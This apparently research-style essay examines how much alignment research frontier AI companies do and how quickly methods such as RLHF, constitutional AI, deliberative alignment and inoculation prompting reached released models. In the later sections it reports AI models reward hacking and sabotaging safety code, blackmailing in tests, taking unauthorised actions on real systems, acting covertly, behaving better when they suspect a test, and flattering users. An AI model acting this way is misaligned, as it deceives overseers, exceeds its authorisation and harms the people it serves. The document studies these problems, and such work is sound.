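Some methods are hard to classify as in-house or academic. Suppose a professor publishes a method in March and joins a lab in June, and the lab releases a model trained with it in December. The method is academic, because a university group published it first, and the lag is nine months. Any improvements the professor makes after June are in-house research. The hire alone would be only weak evidence that the lab used the method. But if academic methods mostly reached labs when their inventors joined, that would support premise 3 by suggesting that papers alone seldom lead labs to adopt a method.

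Inoculation prompting is harder to classify. The paper's two lead authors were Anthropic Fellows, members of a research programme the company runs, and most of the others came from outside organisations. The last two authors, usually the supervisors, were Anthropic employees. For the argument about the gap, it makes more sense to call the work in-house, because the supervisors already worked for the company and could take the method straight to its training team. It might count as outside research if classified by first author. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that another group studied the technique at the same time and named it, so the company can't claim the whole idea.

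A company may also sell a method to its customers without any sign that it uses the method on its own models, as OpenAI does with DPO in its preference fine-tuning product. OpenAI must have got DPO working to sell it, so it is safe to infer that the company tried the method internally, but the sale is not evidence that it trained its own released models with DPO. A customer who trains a model with the product and offers it to the public has adopted DPO.

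## How much alignment research the developers do themselves

The argument that the gap between alignment research and practice has collapsed starts from the premise that the companies deploying frontier models do much of the research. They publish roughly a tenth to a third of the papers, depending on which groups they are compared with. By citations, the leading labs are ahead of the universities that researchers have compared them with. Headcounts are harder to interpret because they depend mostly on whether ordinary post-training counts as alignment research.

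### Papers and citations

Strauss and colleagues made the most direct comparison of companies with universities. They collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with at least one author at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). They classified 1,178 of the 9,439 papers as safety and reliability research, with help from a language model. The universities had 795 of those papers and the companies had 383, about a third of the total.

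Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues based most of their analysis on fractional authorship, which divides each paper among institutions in proportion to their authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half the paper and half its citations. This shrinks the sample by about two-fifths, because it leaves out the shares of co-authors at other institutions, but it hardly changes the balance between companies and universities. After the adjustment, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' 1,527 papers and 12% of the universities' 3,578, or roughly 240 and 430 papers. Companies therefore produced about 36% of the safety and reliability papers. Google DeepMind alone published more safety papers than any of the six universities.

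Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety research than any of the universities. Across generative AI research as a whole, the companies produced 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations, averaging 78 per paper against 22 for the universities. After Strauss and colleagues adjusted for topic, a company paper still had about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with 2% or less for a university paper.

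Citation totals can depend heavily on a few papers. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which made RLHF standard, appears in the data only as an earlier version with no citations. The full paper had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised the total for all of OpenAI's generative AI research, which was 17,709, by almost three-quarters.

Citations also reflect more than the quality of the work, since anyone who studies a famous model will probably cite its developer. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies are also more insular in what they cite. It also describes earlier work in which the most influential papers came from collaborations between companies and universities. Strauss and colleagues themselves warn that citation counts don't measure originality, since universities often establish the basic ideas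 that companies later refine. The labs' lead in citations is therefore weak evidence that they do most of the research, though it is good evidence that they influence what other researchers work on.

The sample is also far from the whole field. It leaves out universities outside the United States and non-profit groups such as Redwood Research, unless they wrote a paper with one of the eleven institutions. Adding them would lower the companies' share. Other gaps work in the companies' favour or against them:

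- Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website, so they probably missed some company work.
- They counted every research post on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites as generative AI research. Papers from the publication database OpenAlex, their other source, needed a term such as "language model" or "transformer" in the title or abstract.
- "Safety and reliability" is broader than alignment. It includes research on ethics and bias, where universities are much more prominent, while the companies concentrate on alignment and testing. Within these eleven institutions, the companies' share of alignment research alone is therefore probably higher than a third.

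### Conference papers and who led them

Another approach is to start with the papers and then look up who wrote them. A 2026 count did this for three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019, although NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place. A language model read each title and abstract and classed 2,328 papers as AI safety. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

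Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. These add up to 232, or about 10% of the roughly 2,300 papers with a retrievable full text. The combined share could be lower, since a paper with authors at two of the labs counts twice. But the search for affiliations missed an estimated one in ten, and correcting for that would raise the share to about 11%.

The share is far below a third mainly because this count compares the labs with everyone else, rather than with six universities. Only about 600 of the papers have a known link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder. The three labs appear on up to 39% of those 600, which is close to what Strauss and colleagues found. The other 1,700 or so come mostly from researchers outside the dedicated safety field, and that group has grown fastest. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a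 link to the field, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

The better denominator depends on whether the 1,700 papers count as alignment research. Many deal with adversarial robustness (how well a model withstands inputs designed to fool it), which researchers studied long before chatbots. A lab would still have to notice and adopt a useful method from one of these papers, so they belong in a test of the gap. But academic work is more likely than lab work to appear at conferences, because university researchers need conference papers for their careers, while lab staff can put their results in a blog post.

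Google DeepMind's total also depends on what counts as its own work. It appears on 107 papers and led 42 of them. Only those 42 are in-house research, and they make up less than 2% of the conference safety papers.

Mentoring accounts for some of the other 65 papers. MATS, an independent programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, led 48 papers, more than any other organisation in the count. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind supplied a high number of MATS mentors, while OpenAI supplied one. If a Google DeepMind mentor proposes a project and supervises a MATS researcher who carries it out, the paper counts as led by MATS. Inoculation prompting raised the same problem. The number of papers that Google DeepMind staff effectively directed is therefore probably between 42 and 107.

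Strauss and colleagues, by contrast, found surprisingly little co-authorship between their companies and universities. The two results are compatible if lab researchers work with outsiders mainly through programmes like MATS, or with universities other than those six. Labs can also influence outside research without being listed as authors. In 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for work on the safety of superhuman AI, and it gives safety researchers up to $1,000 each in free use of its models. A paper supported this way still counts as academic if a university group led it.

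### Which topics the companies study

The companies' share of the papers would matter less if they mostly measured problems and left the solutions to others. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted by topic 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, dated between January 2022 and July 2024. Each paper was on a company website or had a first author at one of the three companies. The table sets some of their categories beside the nearest ones from the conference count.

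| Topic | Share of 80 company papers, 2022–24 | Share of 2,328 conference papers, 2019–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback and oversight | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness | 13% | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 2% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1% | 0.2% |
| Control | 0% | 0.4% |

The categories match only roughly. For example, the conference figure for evaluations covers only tests of dangerous capabilities. But the companies' interests were fairly similar to everyone else's, though the companies did more work on human feedback and evaluations.

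Of the 80 company papers, 45 were about fixes: human feedback, robustness, unlearning (making a model lose dangerous knowledge) and safety by design (building systems that are safe from the start, for instance with formal proofs). This may have changed since. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, lists Anthropic's main outputs for that year, most of which test models or interpret their internal workings. Constitutional Classifiers, a defence against prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, is one of the few new safeguards on the list.

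Delaney and colleagues identified three neglected topics that they did not expect companies to take up much more:

- **Model organisms of misalignment** are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave, so that they can study the problem. Publicity about such a model could alarm people and encourage regulation. If one of the company's products later failed in a similar way, a court might also be more likely to find the company negligent, because it had known of the danger.
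- **Multi-agent safety** deals with harm from interactions between AI systems. When several companies' systems are involved, it may be unclear which company is to blame, so each has less reason to prevent the harm.
- **Safety by design** is long-term work that might require a move away from deep learning, the basis of all the companies' products.

The count for multi-agent safety is zero partly because the search missed relevant work. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents, but its title contained none of the search terms. A researcher familiar with Google DeepMind's interpretability work estimated that the search also missed about half of those papers.

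Delaney and colleagues also found no company papers on control, which aims to stop a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. They expected companies to take an interest if outsiders showed that control was promising. By late 2025, Arb Research listed a control team at Anthropic and a "loss of control" team at Google DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues' forecast for model organisms looks less accurate, at least for Anthropic, which in 2025 tested ways of detecting lies on a collection of dishonest models. They had allowed for this because Anthropic researchers pioneered the use of model organisms.

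Academics have not filled these gaps at the main conferences either. The 2026 count includes only nine papers on control and five on model organisms in more than seven years, but 45 on multi-agent safety.

### Staff

Headcounts could show how much effort goes into work that never becomes a paper. Arb Research estimated safety teams as a share of each company's staff in 2025:

| Company | Safety team as a share of all staff |
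|---|---|
| Anthropic | under 5% |
| Google DeepMind | under 3% |
| OpenAI | under 3% |
| Meta | under 2% |
| xAI | under 1% |

These are rough upper limits. The reviewers used only public information and spent about two hours on each survey entry. Meta describes safety as "integrated into" its work on capabilities, so a count of its safety teams could miss people who do relevant research.

The columnist Parmy Olson published a newer estimate in March in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

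The two estimates are hard to reconcile. For 200 people to be under 3% of OpenAI's staff, the company would need more than 6,600 employees, well over half of the four labs' combined workforce. OpenAI's safety staff may have grown faster than the rest of the company, but the two counts likely included different people, because "safety" can cover very different jobs. Mentat points out that Olson's count does not define a safety role, which could mean alignment research, adversarial testing, policy work or enforcing the rules for users. Arb Research's list of 13 safety teams at Anthropic is similarly mixed, with teams for interpretability and control but also one for trust and safety and one for the models' welfare.

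Including post-training makes a bigger difference than any of these. Arb Research's category "iterative alignment" covers the ordinary work of adjusting a model's behaviour through training. Post-training teams at most labs do this work, and the survey puts their size at more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense". Adding 500 people to Olson's 373 would bring the total to about 870, or 8% of 11,000 employees. This figure is rough because some of the 500 work at other companies and the two groups may overlap.

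The choice of definition could affect the labs' share of the whole field even more. Suppose that 600 people outside the labs work on alignment. If only the 373 count as the labs' alignment researchers, the labs employ 38% of the field. If the post-training staff count as well, the labs employ 59%.

There is a reasonable case for including post-training staff. RLHF began as a safety technique, and a team that trains a model to follow its users' intentions is doing alignment work in the ordinary sense. Delaney and colleagues say there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. Their largest category, human feedback, contains methods that make a model both safer and more useful.

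But much post-training has little to do with alignment. A team may spend months improving a model's answers in mathematics or adapting a known method to a new model. Post-training teams also mostly apply methods rather than discover them. If applying a method counts as alignment research, the premise becomes true by definition and no longer helps to show that discoveries reach deployed models. A better count would include only the post-training staff who develop new alignment methods, but outsiders don't know how many there are.

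Another possible measure is computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate it and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. The company also plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. If other labs did the same, researchers could compare how much computing power each devotes to safety, as well as how many people.

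### What the counts miss

Safety made up 16% of the companies' adjusted generative AI papers, but safety teams are under 5% of staff at every company in Arb Research's table. Part of the difference comes from employees who don't write papers, such as salespeople and lawyers. Labs also publish safety research more readily than research that makes their models more capable. The share of a company's papers that are about safety is therefore poor evidence that it devotes a large share of its research to safety.

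Some safety research also stays unpublished, and Delaney and colleagues give several reasons. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, so publishing it could help competitors or affect national security. Details of a defence against misuse could help people get around it. These reasons apply less to interpretability results, which are relatively unproblematic to publish. Counts of papers may therefore miss more of the work closest to a product, which is also the most likely to reach deployed models.

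Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on "strategic" papers is one sign of stricter publication rules. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published AI research fell across the institutions they studied between 2023 and 2024, particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be publishing less for competitive reasons. They also note that it changed from a pure research lab into the developer of Gemini, Google's main family of models, which could have reduced its output without any new rule. Their figures cover generative AI as a whole, so they don't show whether safety papers fell as much.

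Staff may also become more cautious about working with outsiders. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 warned that their dismissal could discourage colleagues from raising concerns and working with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). If they are right, joint papers could become rarer even without a change in publication policy.

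Other work is public but in formats that the counts leave out. Anthropic publishes some of its research only on a separate alignment blog, including posts on inoculation prompting and on a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI, so a count of its main research page would miss it. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, but Arb Research observes that OpenAI's, at about 60 pages each, now contain a large amount of the company's public safety work. The conference count excludes both blog posts and system cards.

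Including these would raise the companies' share but make the items counted less comparable. Delaney and colleagues counted one of Anthropic's collections of short interpretability updates as a paper because the company's website called it one. In their total of 80, it counts the same as a study that took a large team a year.

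## What happened to methods developed inside the labs

If the gap between research and practice has closed, companies should be adopting their own alignment methods quickly and abandoning few of them. Most of the in-house methods with a documented history reached a released model within about four months of publication, and some were in a released model before publication. RLHF, the most influential of them, took more than four years. The number of abandoned methods is much harder to establish than the speed of adoption, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both cut back large research programmes, and some of the reasons are public.

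### Methods that reached released models

RLHF in its modern form dates from June 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like the desired behaviour. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Academic researchers had worked on the basic idea earlier. In 2008, Knox and Stone at the University of Texas at Austin trained simple agents on human ratings.

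At first RLHF had no obvious product use, because OpenAI did not sell access to a language model until 2020. In the meantime its researchers adapted the method to text. In 2019 they used it to change the style of GPT-2's continuations of a passage. In 2020 they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and people preferred the results to summaries by human writers. In January 2022 OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default in its service for developers, and it published the paper in March. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT model, the reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

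OpenAI said at the time that developers had been testing InstructGPT models for more than a year, so the lag may have been closer to three and a half years than four and a half. Much of that time was probably spent waiting for language models good enough to be worth steering. Other companies then adopted the method. Meta trained Llama 2, released in July 2023, with several rounds of RLHF and separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, according to the Interconnects review of training recipes.

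Anthropic published constitutional AI in December 2022, in a paper by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues. The method replaces human judgments about harm, but not about helpfulness, with judgments by a model that works from a short list of written principles. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a principle, and rewrites it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model picks the better of two answers according to a principle. The developer trains a reward model on those choices and then proceeds as in RLHF.

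Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and published the model's constitution in May. Anthropic still uses a constitution, though it has grown from a list of principles into a long document. To prepare their training data, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude a section of the current constitution and had it rewrite its draft answers, a process that closely resembles the critique and revision method of 2022.

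Deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2024, trains a model to reason about safety policies in its chain of thought. The model first receives a request with the relevant policy and writes a chain of thought that applies it. A second model, which also has the policy, discards the poor examples. The developer then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so the model has to learn to recall the rules and reason from them unaided. Finally, the developer applies reinforcement learning, using a judge that has access to the policy. The original constitutional AI, by contrast, used its principles only to produce and grade training data. OpenAI had already used deliberative alignment for o1, which it released about two weeks before the paper.

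In January 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described constitutional classifiers, which block forbidden content without changing the main model's training. The developer writes a list of what is permitted, such as ordinary chemistry, and what is forbidden, such as instructions for chemical weapons. A language model uses the list to generate a large set of synthetic conversations for training two classifiers. One screens what users send, and the other screens the main model's answer as it is written and can stop it midway.

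An early prototype classifier held up against more than 3,000 hours of attacks by volunteers, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The team tested an improved version on 10,000 synthetic attempts to get around the safeguards, and the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, although the system needed 23.7% more computation. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on classifiers of this kind for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and its safety policy required stronger safeguards in that case.

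| Method | First published | First documented use in a released model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | InstructGPT, January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Claude, March 2023 | 3 months |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | o1, December 2024 | 2 weeks before publication |
| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 4 months |
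| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | Claude (model not specified), by November 2025 | Under 2 months |
| Training on ethical advice and the constitution (*Teaching Claude Why*) | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months before publication |

The lags are short or negative partly because companies are free to publish after deployment. Where the date is known, it is better to measure from when the company noticed the problem. Anthropic found the blackmail behaviour in tests while training the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, and included the remedies in Opus 4.5 that November. Six months from problem to remedy is still fast. One likely reason is that the same people do alignment research and work on training. Anthropic describes its alignment researchers' work as developing methods, environments and datasets for training Claude.

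### Inoculation prompting, a mixed case

Inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit, came from inside and outside the labs at almost the same time. Two groups published papers on it in early October 2025: Wichers and colleagues, supervised by Anthropic employees, and Tan and colleagues, who had ties to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit research organisation. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. When the training prompts included the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. Arb Research lists a third paper, on a closely related technique, by Azarbal and colleagues, who included Alex Turner of Google DeepMind.

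In November 2025, Anthropic reported on the technique in more realistic conditions. MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly Anthropic staff, gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks from the company's own reinforcement learning, then trained it on those tasks. The model learned to earn the reward without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. It then began to misbehave in unrelated settings too, and even sabotaged code for safety research. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated almost every time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

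When Anthropic published these results, it said it had been using inoculation prompting in training Claude, and recommended it as a backstop when other measures miss cheating. It did not name the models or say when it had started. The company's statement supports "used in a released model" but not "standard across releases".

Later work on inoculation prompting is mostly encouraging. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat under inoculation prompts scored about as well on tests of wider misbehaviour as models that never learned to cheat. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the worry that common fixes can hide misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. Inoculation prompting seems open to this problem, since the model learns to misbehave when given a particular instruction, and a user might write something similar.

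The quick adoption fits the claim that in-house methods reach practice fast, but it is weak evidence that developing a method in-house speeds its adoption. Outsiders had the same idea at the same time, and the method is easy to try because it only changes some prompts. Anthropic might have adopted it nearly as quickly from Tan and colleagues' paper alone.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

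A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, and no single number has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list, *x*, as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary that it has learned:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern across the numbers, each *f* measures how strongly that pattern is present, and *b* is a constant. Training reduces the reconstruction error and penalises the network for using many patterns at once, so nearly all the *f*s are zero for any given piece of text. Researchers hoped each pattern would match a concept a person could recognise, such as deception. If so, they could check a model for dangerous concepts without having to guess in advance how it represented them.

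Anthropic and a group of outside researchers published the first results from applying sparse autoencoders to language models within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. It said the work had used about 15% as much computation as training the 9-billion-parameter model.

By 2025 the company's interpretability team wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders had practical uses. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested them on detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful, including prompts that use jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). They compared the method with an activation probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal states. Both methods learned from 4,046 examples. The main test used 3,850 examples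 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The team expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage on this task, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental features of the training data.

The activation probe scored above 0.999 on the new examples, where the score is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. A classifier that used a single pattern from the sparse autoencoder could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 patterns fitted that data well but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap for single patterns. When the team trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the score on new examples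 fell by about 0.04 to 0.05, so the autoencoder was losing some of the relevant information.

The comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. While preparing the data, the team noticed that one of the most useful patterns responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this and similar flaws, which presumably helped the probe as well. Smith and colleagues also cite Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders in detecting misuse of biology.

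Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that they were giving lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. They said their own result alone would not have changed their plans, but several other groups had reported similar failures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at spotting flaws in datasets. This confirmation was not fully independent, because two members of the Google DeepMind team were co-authors. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that vanished once they found a strong baseline.

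Sparse autoencoders count as attrition because they were promising and did not become a routine safeguard at Google DeepMind, but the company probably lost little by cutting back on them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, tested four leading designs on artificial data where the researchers knew the true features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Like many of the medical discoveries that Ioannidis and colleagues followed, the method may have looked better at first than it was.

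Smith and colleagues still recommended sparse autoencoders for exploring puzzling behaviour when a researcher doesn't know what to look for. But by December 2025 the team's wider programme had changed too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards problems where the team could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the interpretability team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

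### Superalignment at OpenAI

OpenAI's Superalignment programme stalled for different reasons. OpenAI announced it in July 2023, under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 RLHF paper. The programme aimed to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement.

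The programme's best-known experiments dealt with a weakness of RLHF, which depends on people judging a model's answers and may fail when the model is superhuman and they can't. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied an analogous problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published in December 2023. They fine-tuned a small model on a task, used it to label new examples, some of them wrongly, and trained a much larger model on those labels. If the large model merely copied its supervisor, it would do no better. If it already had the ability and the labels only had to indicate the task, it might do well despite the mistakes.

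They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

share recovered = (*T* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

*W* is the small model's accuracy, *T* is the large model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels, and *C* is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. For example, if *W* is 60%, *T* is 75% and *C* is 90%, the large model has recovered half the gap between *W* and *C*.

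When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised a student from the GPT-4 family, ordinary training recovered around a quarter of the gap on standard language tasks. The share rose to nearly 80% when the researchers trained the student to favor its own confident answers over the supervisor's labels. But ordinary training recovered only about 10% on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is the task a reward model performs. The method was therefore weakest where a lab would most need it. It was a promising start on a long-term problem but not ready for a product.

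Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power. Leike later led alignment research at Anthropic.

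OpenAI continued to do alignment research and published deliberative alignment seven months later, but Arb Research could find no named successor to the programme at the end of 2025. Arb's survey lists several later papers that build on weak-to-strong training, including work that combines it with debate between models. OpenAI has not said that it used weak-to-strong training in a released model.

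### Obstacles within one company

Both teams had the access to models that outsiders lack, and neither had to persuade another organisation to use its work. Their difficulties therefore show what can still block a method when one organisation does both the research and the deployment.

Computing power is scarce even in frontier labs, which also need it to train new models and serve customers, so researchers adjust their methods. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments with supervised fine-tuning, which let them try many versions of a dataset quickly. They had also used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, with similar effects. A method whose benefits appear only in a full training run of the largest model is much harder to test. Constitutional classifiers had the further drawback of using extra computation on every request.

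Commercial priorities favour some methods over others. RLHF made models more useful, constitutional AI reduced the need for human raters, and the classifiers let Anthropic release Opus 4 without breaking its own safety policy. Weak-to-strong training was meant for systems that did not yet exist, so delaying it cost no sales. Commercial pressure can also lead a lab to release a bad change, as in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

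A method must also fit into a process that many teams share. In the Interconnects conversation, Lambert says anyone running a complicated post-training effort is "wrangling an org chart". If a company merges specialist models into one, an alignment team may have to show that its method still works after the merge, and get people whose main job is to improve coding or mathematics to agree to it.

The need to beat a simple baseline is a healthier obstacle, because a lab should drop a complicated method when a simple one works as well. The test that counted against sparse autoencoders also showed Google DeepMind how effective activation probes were. But simple methods can fail too, for reasons that even the developer doesn't understand. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that when Google DeepMind tried to remove a bad habit from a model by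 deleting examples of it from the fine-tuning data, this often worked surprisingly poorly. Engels and Nanda studied a version of Gemini that had gone through fine-tuning only, and found that it confused dates and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both habits came largely from the "teacher" model that had written the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the habit, while deleting the prompts did not.

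### Deployed and effective

A company can use a method in every model it sells without solving the problem the method was meant for. For example, Anthropic's first remedy for blackmail was to train Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on invented scenarios that closely resembled the tests. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. They consider this kind of training risky because it makes a test worse at detecting misalignment but does little to reduce misalignment in general.

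*Teaching Claude Why* describes a search for a better method, using the average rate of misbehaviour in three invented situations where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The most efficient training data were conversations in which Claude gives users ethical advice. Most of their effect came from having Claude rewrite its draft answers to fit the constitution. Training on the rewritten answers lowered the misbehaviour rate from 22% to about 1%, compared with 19% when the rewriting step was left out.

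Anthropic also checked whether the gains would survive later training. It ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller Claude model, using tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions that had first trained on documents about the constitution stayed ahead of the one that hadn't. Anthropic applied these techniques to Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the blackmail tests, and to every model it released after that until the post appeared in May 2026.

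This is stronger evidence than most companies give for a training method, because the tests differed from the training data. However, most of the experiments used smaller models, and Kutasov and colleagues had no systematic evidence of how the methods would work on larger ones. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers about its values when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, which suggests that the training had not fully made the model identify with the Claude character. They also did not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* gives a reason for caution on this point. It describes a model trained on documents saying that such cheating was compatible with good values, as a substitute for inoculation prompts. The model defended this belief under hostile questioning and in debate, but the training did not prevent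 the wider misbehaviour that followed from learning to cheat.

Lindsey was less favourable in December 2026, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which showed that some training data generalise much better than others. But Lindsey's assessment came from the same company seven months later, after more experience with stronger models, and it suggests that the May techniques had not solved the problem.

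In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. In a fourth, during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to security failures and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The testers had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the incidents provide little evidence about classifiers. They provide better evidence about training, which the models had been through as usual. Even so, nobody knows how a model without Anthropic's newer alignment training would have behaved in the same tests, and it might well have done worse.

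In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used a version of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method, to train models not to act covertly against the wishes of their users or developers. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also described their situation as a test more often, and they behaved better when they did. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

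### Failures that nobody publishes

The table includes only methods that reached a released model. Companies have little reason to write up methods they tried and dropped. Staff get more credit for successes, and an account of a failed safety method may embarrass the company or help a competitor avoid the same mistake.

The failures that became public did so for unusual reasons. Smith and colleagues posted their results as notes that they didn't think would make a good paper, and Engels and Nanda also shared their findings as an informal update. The public learned of the trouble inside Superalignment largely because one of its leaders resigned and said why. Two of these examples come from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, probably more because it is willing to publish negative results than because it fails more often.

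Successful papers sometimes report failures too. Kutasov and colleagues reported several datasets that worked poorly on the way to a method that worked. A project that produced nothing usable would not have led to such a paper.

Medicine has a partial remedy for unpublished results. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that the researchers did not register in advance, so anyone can search the registers for trials that never produced a paper. Frontier labs keep no comparable public list of the alignment methods they set out to test.

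## How direct preference optimization works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023. *Direct Preference Optimization* showed that a developer can pursue the goal of RLHF by training the main model directly on preference pairs.

The code for DPO's loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) fits in a few lines. A team that already did RLHF had the data and most of the software it needed to try the method.

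### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The derivation uses three quantities:

- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x.
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. It has usually been through supervised fine-tuning.
- r(x, y) is the reward, a score for how good the answer is.

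The first of four steps is to write down what RLHF tries to maximise:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

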